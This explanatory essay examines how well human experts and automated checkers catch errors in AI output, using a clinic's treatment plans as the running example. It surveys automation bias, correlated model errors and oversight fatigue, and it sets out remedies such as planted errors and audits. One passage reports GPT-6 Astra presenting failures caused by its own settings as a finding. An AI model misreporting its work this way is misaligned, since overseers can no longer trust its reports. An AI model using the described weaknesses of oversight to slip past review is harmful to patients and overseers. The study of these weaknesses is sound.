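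A second copy of a model is a poor independent check because it tends to fail where the first one failed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. They found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own, and that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

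Using a checker from another company only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models shared many errors even across companies.

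Suppose the clinic's system misreads an ambiguous note, concludes that a tumour has not spread, and drafts a coherent plan on that basis. A checker built on a similar model would probably misread the note in the same way and find that the plan fits. Asking it to check again, or taking a majority vote among several such checkers, would not help much. A checker that worked from the scan itself would have a better chance of catching the error, because the note's misleading wording would not affect it.

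This is the covariance problem that Strigini and colleagues described for people and software reading X-rays, but here it arises between two pieces of software. It also affects testing, because a checker's high catch rate on one model's errors may not hold for a drafting system more like the checker. A clinic therefore needs to know how well the checker catches errors made by the drafting system the clinic uses.

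### How AI models did on Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee and had one attempt per task, with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected each piece of these two models' work or sent it back for revision.

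The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer versions of both. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

A few tasks from one organisation show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of a professional standard, though they cannot show how well it would do in a clinic.

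In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own limit had caused them. A checker that read only the write-up could easily have judged it clear and consistent. To catch the mistake, a grader had to ask why so many runs had failed and look at the settings.

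The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects. Human evaluators compare every deliverable with a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When the test launched, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

### Testing a checker on six errors a year

None of these studies gives the catch rate of a particular checker on a particular clinic's plans. The clinic could try to measure it, but it has only six wrong plans a year to learn from.

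Suppose the software catches all six. A checker with a true catch rate of 61% would still do that about 5% of the time, so the clinic can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 61%. After n catches and no misses, the lower limit is

0.05^(1/n)

Lijo's audit calculation used the "rule of three", an approximation that here puts the checker's miss rate below about 3/n. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. The approximation is rough for n = 6, where it gives a maximum miss rate of 50% instead of the exact 39%, but it improves as n grows.

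The specialist's review stops being worth its cost when the software's catch rate rises above roughly 85%. To show a rate that high, the software needs to catch twenty errors in a row by the rule of three, or nineteen by the exact formula. Either takes more than three years. If it misses one, it needs to catch 29 out of 30, which takes five years. Even a good checker would probably fail the test, because one that catches 90% of errors has only about a 14% chance of catching nineteen in a row. An update to the drafting system or the checker during that time could mean starting the count again.

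False rejections are much easier to measure, because the clinic has 294 sound plans a year. If the software flags none of them, the clinic can be confident that the software's false rejection rate is below about 1%. After a year, the clinic may know that rate quite precisely but still know very little about how often the software misses a wrong plan.

The calculation also assumes that somebody knows which six plans were wrong. In practice, the clinic mostly knows about the errors its specialist found, which may be the easier ones. In the earlier case, the software catches 70% of errors and the specialist catches 60%, but she catches only 20% of those the software misses. The software therefore catches 90% of the errors she finds. From this, the clinic would conclude that the software misses about one wrong plan every two years, when it really misses nearly two a year. Collecting more data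 of the same kind would make the clinic more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

A high-volume service has far more errors on which to test an automated checker. If the messaging service's experts find 200 errors in a careful reading of 10,000 messages, the service can estimate a catch rate of around 85% to within about five percentage points, and it can repeat the test whenever the model changes. When volume is low enough for a person to read everything, there are few errors to test on, so it is hard to show that software could take over.

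### Past, planted and pooled errors

A developer could reply that the clinic can test the checker without waiting for new errors. The clinic can use old plans with known mistakes, or plant mistakes in sound plans, as the contractors did with code for McAleese and colleagues. Ten similar clinics could also pool their cases and collect sixty errors a year instead of six. If a checker caught all sixty, the lower limit on its catch rate would be about 95%.

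This is a good reply, and a clinic that buys a checker should ask for such tests. The tests could follow the procedure that Chatrath and colleagues use for oversight policies. They choose a policy on one set of cases, freeze it, and then test it on cases not used to choose it. Without the second set, a developer who tried fifty settings and kept the best would report a catch rate that was partly due to luck.

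But the result applies to live plans only if the test errors resemble live ones. Past errors include only those that somebody noticed, and an older system may have made them. Planted errors are limited to what somebody thought of. Errors from other clinics may reflect different scanners, patients or ways of writing notes.

A checker's catch rate can depend heavily on the mix of errors in the test. In an invented example, a test contains fifty dose miscalculations and ten plausible misreadings of the patient's notes. The checker catches all the miscalculations and four of the misreadings, or 90% of the errors. If live use produces five misreadings for every miscalculation, the same checker catches only half the errors. Adding another thousand errors to the test in the original proportions would narrow the margin of error around 90%, but it would not move the estimate closer to the live rate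 of 50%.

The developer can report a separate catch rate for each kind of error, so that the clinic can weight the rates by how often each kind occurs there. But the clinic must estimate those frequencies from a few errors a year, and no test covers a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Tests on past, planted and pooled cases are therefore better at exposing a bad checker than at showing that a good one can replace the specialist. For example, if the checker misses half of the planted misreadings, the clinic knows it cannot rely on the checker to catch them.

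### Where software can check exactly

A program can check some work against fixed rules, without relying on a judge's opinion. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an AI system or a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. Barring bugs in the kernel, it rejects any invalid step, no matter how persuasive the step looks or which model wrote it, so nobody has to estimate from past mistakes how often it catches errors.

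For proofs, automated checking is better than having experts read every line. One of OpenAI's systems proved a result in Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. According to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026), the written proof is 1,147 pages long. A human referee would need months to read it and could still overlook a gap, whereas a proof checker's kernel applies the same rules to every step.

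The kernel cannot determine whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Lean's conventions make this a practical problem. Dividing by zero gives zero, for example, and subtracting five from three also gives zero if the numbers are defined as natural numbers. A statement can therefore look right to a casual reader but mean something different, or something much easier to prove. Someone who understands the subject has to read the definitions and the final statement. Linford reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of the Yang-Mills proof. Because the kernel checks the steps, such experts can concentrate on what the theorem means.

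The clinic can also use exact checks. A program can confirm, more reliably than the specialist, that the dose per session multiplied by the number of sessions equals the total dose, and that no organ receives more than its limit. But the program does not check the outline of the tumour. If the outline is in the wrong place, the radiation can miss part of the tumour even when every calculation is correct. Someone has to compare the outline with the scan to notice the error.

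## How often do experts catch an AI system's mistakes?

The clinic's figures depend on the assumption that the specialist catches 60% of the wrong plans. In most experiments where experts review AI output with known errors, they catch less than 60% of the errors. These experiments are the strongest evidence against case-by-case review.

A study by Biro and colleagues closely resembles the clinic's arrangement. They gave 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, to edit as needed before sending. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.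 Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% called them safe to use.

If the clinic's specialist caught only a third of wrong plans, each review would still prevent an average of $1,333 of harm at a cost of $349, so reviewing the AI's drafts would remain much better than releasing them unread. But if software had already caught 70% of the errors and she caught a third of the rest, her review would prevent only $400 of harm per plan, barely more than it costs. The lower catch rate would also raise the error rate at which plans she writes alone become worse than reviewed AI drafts, from about 0.5% to about 1.1%. Poor error detection is therefore a better argument for not using AI drafts at all than for releasing them without review.

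### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

The two forms of automation bias are errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cautions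 that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems that hospitals use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

Sánchez also describes a small study of errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the typical reader found 71% alone but only 39% with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, and ten readers are too few to give a precise figure. But the drop is what Strigini and colleagues feared for machine-marked X-rays, and suggests that adding software at the clinic could make the specialist less likely to catch what the software misses.

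Doctors have done better with some other kinds of output. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians in the study accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and one in ten cases led to unnecessary drugs.

Training in how AI fails does not reliably enable experts to catch its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half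 received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

The doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. Statistical adjustment widened the gap to 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice got the first choice right in about 62% of the other three. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but the flawed advice still had a large effect.

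### When the system gets worse

A system's accuracy may also change while a reviewer is using it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

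The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them classified each sound on their own before seeing the AI's advice, and those answers did not get worse. From the second block on, participants did worse with the AI than without it. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly whether it had changed. Their confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

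The results also give rough estimates of the two rates the clinic needs. In the last block, every suggestion was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each correct answer was a caught error. Participants caught 58%, which is close to the clinic's assumed 60%, but random guessing would have caught 50%. In the first block, the AI was right about nine sounds in ten and participants were right about 81%, so they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake. At those rates, the clinic's specialist would reject roughly 30 to 60 sound plans a year instead of fifteen.

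The last block was unusual because the researchers had also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although the results did not depend on experience. Few real systems drop from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline might give reviewers more time to notice, but each change would be harder to spot.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should track a system's performance centrally, because they can see patterns that a doctor treating one patient at a time cannot. Even central tracking would be slow to detect a rise in errors at the clinic. The specialist rejects about eighteen plans a year, most of which are sound, and she would reject only three or four more if the system's error rate doubled.

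### Deference to AI, or to any first answer

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether experts would check work more carefully if a colleague, rather than an AI, had done it. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with all five answers already labelled correct or incorrect and a mark of 5 out of 10. The study randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI grader. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and the others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2.

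When the mark of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label made their distance from the fair mark 22% larger. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The effect for harsh marks appeared mainly among younger, more highly educated and technologically confident teachers, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

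The AI label explains only a small part of the failure. Even when the wrong mark came from a colleague, teachers with the corrected answers in front of them removed little more than half of a three-point error. They had little incentive to be careful, since the only reward was a €0.50 charitable donation per survey. But Sánchez describes a similar result among doctors, whose accuracy fell about equally whether the same wrong advice appeared to come from an AI or a human expert.

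Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If so, having a junior doctor draft the plans would not solve the clinic's problem, because the specialist would still start from someone else's answer.

### Judging first

The usual remedy is to have experts make their own judgment before they see the AI's, but this didn't help in the heart-sound experiment. Participants who classified each sound before seeing the AI's advice did no better overall than those who saw the advice first. In the last block they did worse, with 52% of final answers correct compared with 65%. They had often been right on their own but gave up correct answers after seeing the advice. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% accuracy led them to doubt themselves instead of the system.

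Having people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's worked better in a trial with trainee teachers. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 students at a Chinese university to judge first, see the AI's recommendation first or work without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the students chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half the AI recommendations were misleading. In those scenarios, students who judged first matched the experts' plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for students who saw the recommendation first. Students who judged first also copied the misleading recommendation in full less often (26% of the time, compared with 47%). When the recommendation was good, the two groups did about equally well.

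Students who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice also did about as well with misleading advice as students who had no AI. However, they were not experts, and the right answers were a panel's opinion. They may have done better than participants in the heart-sound study because they had to commit to a reason as well as an answer, which they could then compare with the AI's argument. Participants in the heart-sound study gave only "normal" or "abnormal" and a confidence rating.

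In a study of skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues, with nearly 800 participants, experienced doctors resisted bad AI advice better than less-trained participants did. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an account from the lead researcher's department, reports that primary-care doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a wrong answer with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. The doctors deferred to wrong advice less than medical students did, but they deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own.

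Judging first may also make people less likely to accept good advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) reports that 70 American doctors scored an average of 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the doctor did, and 75% when they used only conventional resources. The overall difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following its advice was usually right. The trial is therefore better evidence of how doctors use good advice than of how well they catch bad advice.

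Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctor's answer. When the doctor answered first and entered their diagnoses into the system, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. So for the check to be independent, the AI must not see the doctor's answer either.

To judge first in full, the clinic's specialist would have to write her own plan, at a cost of $900, before looking at the AI's. That would remove the saving in labour and turn the AI into a second opinion on her work. It would be cheaper for her to record only the judgments the plan depends on, such as whether the tumour has spread and where its edges are, before she opens the draft. None of these trials tested that version on treatment plans, but she would at least have her own answers on the points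 where a fluent draft could mislead her.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

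The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, people with AI did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one group of experiments, the AI systems were each 73% accurate. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, which was still less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

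More recent medical studies show both gains and losses. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% on complex cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues used the same cases but instructed GPT-4 to compare its reasoning with the doctor's, and most of the gap between doctors with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone disappeared.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their own errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. When they rejected the AI's recommendation, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time. Professors rejected it more often than junior doctors, but were still right in only 42% of those cases.

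As AI systems improve, letting experts overrule them will therefore do more damage in tasks where the AI is already the better judge. But a reviewer who reduces accuracy can still be worth paying for, as the clinic's specialist is, though only if she catches enough of the serious errors. Most of these studies measure average accuracy or quality, not how many serious errors the reviewer catches.

### Time, evidence and a duty to find faults

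A defender of case-by-case review could object that the experiments tested hurried readers on artificial cases. Qazi and colleagues gave doctors an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while the clinic's specialist has 40. Errors were also far more common in the experiments, affecting half the cases in that trial and four of the 18 message drafts, compared with one in fifty of the clinic's treatment plans. Rarer errors could well be harder to catch, because a reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong has less reason to stay alert.

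Lack of evidence does not explain all the failures. Participants in the heart-sound study could replay each recording as often as they liked, and the Greek teachers had the answers marked for them. Still, doctors at work can do more than re-examine the same evidence. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues surveyed 61 British heart specialists, who said that if an AI contradicted them they would order more tests, review the data or seek a second opinion. They may act differently in practice. Those with more confidence in AI also said they would need to be surer of their own diagnosis before disregarding the AI's.

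*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify independently. Ease of checking may help explain one of the better results for human review, which reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. A clinician who dictated a note knows what it should say, so a wrong word stands out. Omissions are harder to catch, even for that clinician, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

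Telling reviewers that they are responsible seems to do little by itself. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, studied 96 doctors who diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise their answers. Doctors told that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for a control group. Accuracy rose to 71.7% when doctors were reminded about responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed. The doctors who got these reminders also agreed with the AI more and changed their diagnoses more often, so the improvement may have come from accepting good advice rather than catching bad advice.

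None of these experiments gave experienced specialists ample time, the full patient record and the explicit job of finding faults, so the clinic's 60% figure remains untested. The better results with dictated notes make that figure plausible when a reviewer can easily compare the output with what it should say, but an error in a treatment plan built on a misread scan is much harder to catch.

### Loss of skill

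The specialist may review well at first but get worse if she stops writing plans herself. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four centres in Poland before and after the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths. They counted only the 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

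The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or another trend over those six months could account for part of the drop. It also does not show whether the loss lasts or occurs in other specialties. But case-by-case review is especially vulnerable to such a loss, because it relies on the reviewer to see what the AI has missed. A specialist who trained after the AI arrived might never have learned to write a plan without it.

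The clinic could have her write one plan in ten without seeing an AI draft. At 300 plans a year, she would spend 60 hours writing 30 plans and 180 hours reviewing the other 270, in total ten hours more than the 230 she has. To stay within her hours, the clinic would have to reduce its volume to about 287 plans a year.

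## What keeps expert review from becoming a formality?

A skilled specialist may still stop reviewing plans carefully. Her signature looks the same whether she compared a plan with the scans or only glanced at it, so the clinic's paperwork could stay complete even after real review has stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation. When outputs arrive faster than people can review them, reviewers come to trust the system too much, tire of making decisions and approve by reflex. This can start long before any visible failure.

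### Volume, speed and habit

According to *Flow-by-Flow*, proper review is possible only while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the time one careful review takes and C the reviewers' total time. If V grows by a fraction g each year while L and C stay the same, the time left before review no longer fits is

ln(C/(V·L)) / ln(1 + g)

The clinic drafts 300 plans a year, and its specialist has time to review 345. Growth of 10% a year would use up that slack in about 18 months. Hiring a second specialist would add another seven years. Capping the number of plans would keep the workload manageable for as long as the clinic kept the cap.

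In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and procedures, and former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A monthly scorecard showed how many cases each doctor had cleared. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and was "not efficient". Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. If the former employees are right, review became a formality because the process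 gave doctors almost nothing to review, not because they gradually became careless.

Policyholders sued. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The court held that this promise could not mean an algorithm decides and a director "pushes the button". It added that, on the facts alleged, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. The court dismissed other claims, including some from three plaintiffs whose cases the system had not handled. Cigna (2025) denies breaking the law and denies that the system is an "algorithm". The allegations remain unproven. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order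 to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes a schedule for arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

Review has declined more gradually in open-source AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues found that regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Reviewers still looked at about 80% of the proposed changes that showed no sign of AI use, but they wrote only 46% as many comments per thousand lines as before, and only 36% as many on changes with detectable AI use. These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since cleaner code would also attract fewer of them.

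Repetition can weaken review even without a backlog. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably harmless. But in a test with dangerous commands, people blocked only 143 of 1,053, according to the software site Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

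Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they turn work down when they have something substantial to consider. The clinic's specialist reads six or seven plans a week and spends 40 minutes on each, which is much more like reviewing the agent's plans than clicking through permission requests. Fatigue from repetition is therefore a smaller danger for her than the rarity of errors.

### The rarer the error, the more often people miss it

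People miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

People seem to miss rare targets for several reasons. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading account with two thresholds: how much evidence a searcher needs before calling something a target, and how long she looks before giving up. When targets are rare, she demands more evidence and gives up sooner, though her eyesight is no worse. Earlier studies found much the same pattern in radiologists and airport security officers as in novices. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence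 targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, based on a study of 60 people searching for common or rare targets.

Most of these experiments used simple images that people judged within seconds. Reading a treatment plan takes more time and reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ. The direction is still worrying, because improving an AI system can make people worse at reviewing it.

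A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily make patients less safe. In the 2005 experiment, searchers would have missed 35 targets per 1,000 images when half the images contained one, and only three per 1,000 when 1% did. Suppose the clinic's system improves from 2% wrong plans to 0.5%, and the specialist's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. About one wrong plan a year then reaches a patient, compared with two or three before. But each review now prevents only $300 of harm and costs about $350, so the clinic would have good financial reason to drop it. If she had stayed alert and still caught 60%, each review would prevent $600 of harm and be worth keeping. After a smaller improvement, patients might gain nothing. If the system got 1% of plans wrong and she caught only 20% of those, as many wrong plans would get through as before.

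Taking a majority vote among several reviewers does not reliably help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a condition in which 10% of cases were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and the group's pooled answer missed even more. If three specialists each caught 40% of wrong plans independently, a majority vote would catch only 35%. Stopping a plan whenever any one of them objected would catch 78%, but if each specialist wrongly rejected 5% of sound plans, it would also stop about 14% of the sound plans.

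### Caps and minimum times

A cap on cases per reviewer directly limits each reviewer's workload. The evidence that caps improve review is mostly indirect. For example, patent examiners did worse work when they had less time per application.

The clinic has to account for rejections when it sets the cap. The figure of 345 plans a year assumes that the specialist approves every one, but she rejects about 6%. If she spends two hours rewriting each rejected plan, her 230 hours cover only about 290 plans, slightly fewer than the clinic now drafts. Above that number, every rejection takes time from another patient's review, which gives her a reason to approve doubtful plans.

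A minimum time per case would prevent 1.2-second reviews, but it cannot make reviewers look carefully. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed in the laboratory, including a delay before people could answer and an eye tracker that showed searchers which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Caruso and colleagues cite work in which a forced delay made people less inclined to answer "nothing there", so the evidence on delays is mixed. If lapses of attention cause most misses, though, extra minutes will help only when the reviewer spends them thinking about the case. Recorded times would still be useful to the clinic, because a fall in the typical review from 40 minutes to 12 would show that something had gone wrong, but a steady 40 minutes would not rule out problems.

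### Evidence that the AI did not write

Reviewers also need the original evidence, because the reasons given in a draft plan are no substitute for the scans and notes. In a paper about policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) warn against relying on a language model's own explanation of its answer. They cite studies that found such explanations often leave out the factors that produced the answer.

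The same problem arises one step earlier if AI also prepares the evidence. Relins and Birks point out that a summary of an incident report looks low-stakes until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. At the clinic, if the specialist checks the plan against an AI summary of the patient's notes instead of the notes themselves, she can miss a mistake in the summary however carefully she reads.

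Even with the evidence in front of them, though, reviewers can follow bad advice, as the heart-sound experiment showed.

### Planted errors

Airports in many countries test their baggage screeners during ordinary work. A system called Threat Image Projection adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, and tells a screener who spots it that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

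Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T present in 10% of the real trials. Adding 50 trials with known targets, each followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets that students found. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Later experiments suggested that the planted targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with real targets of the same kind. A specialist who often meets planted dose errors may therefore get better at finding dose errors without getting better at noticing a misread scan.

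Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven manipulations. Only one, bursts of common targets with feedback, improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image, though it could still be better than a single reader without them.

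The stronger reason to plant errors is to measure the reviewer's catch rate, which the clinic can hardly do with six wrong plans a year. Suppose it adds 30 faulty plans. They take 20 hours to review and raise the share of wrong plans she sees from 2% to about 11%. If she catches 18 of them, the clinic can estimate her catch rate on such errors at 60%, give or take about 18 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to ten points would take more than 90 planted plans, but even the rough estimate would be enough to identify a reviewer who was catching almost nothing. The clinic must make sure a planted plan can never reach a patient, even if she signs it.

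Ordinary feedback is a poor substitute. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues review, telling people after each case whether they were right often strengthened their bias towards answering "nothing there", because that was nearly always the correct answer.

### The power to reject and responsibility for the decision

A reviewer has real power to reject an output only if the organisation can handle rejections. ProPublica reported that managers at Cigna tracked how many cases doctors cleared, and that opening a file would have slowed the doctors down. The clinic can avoid that pressure by setting aside time for rejected plans to be rewritten, ideally by someone other than the specialist, and by never judging her on her speed or approval rate.

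Responsibility for the decision is harder to make effective. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling doctors that they bore full responsibility barely changed their accuracy. Bodkin and colleagues cite an older study by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. People who are told they are responsible may not feel accountable. Incentives can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect.

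Incentives to review carefully work only if missed errors come to light. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so a doctor who wrongly denied a claim would rarely hear about it. A missed error in a cancer treatment plan may take years to show up, and even then no one may connect the outcome with the plan. Planting errors in some plans lets a clinic hold the specialist accountable for misses much sooner. But if the clinic doesn't give her enough time to review the plans, she becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system she could not control.

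### Oral tests of understanding

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI companies, to test whether people understood what they approved. The auditors study a piece of work in advance, then call in those responsible at short notice, leaving them little time to cram, for a meeting that resembles a thesis defence. Staff must show that they thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed, and that they know the results well. They need not explain the inner workings of the AI model, which nobody fully understands. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, and a fail pauses any release that depends on the work. Staff face no personal penalty, which is meant to reduce the temptation to cheat.

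If a fraction r of all pieces of work would fail, the number of random audits needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure is

ln(0.01) / ln(1 − r)

This gives 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if a twentieth would.

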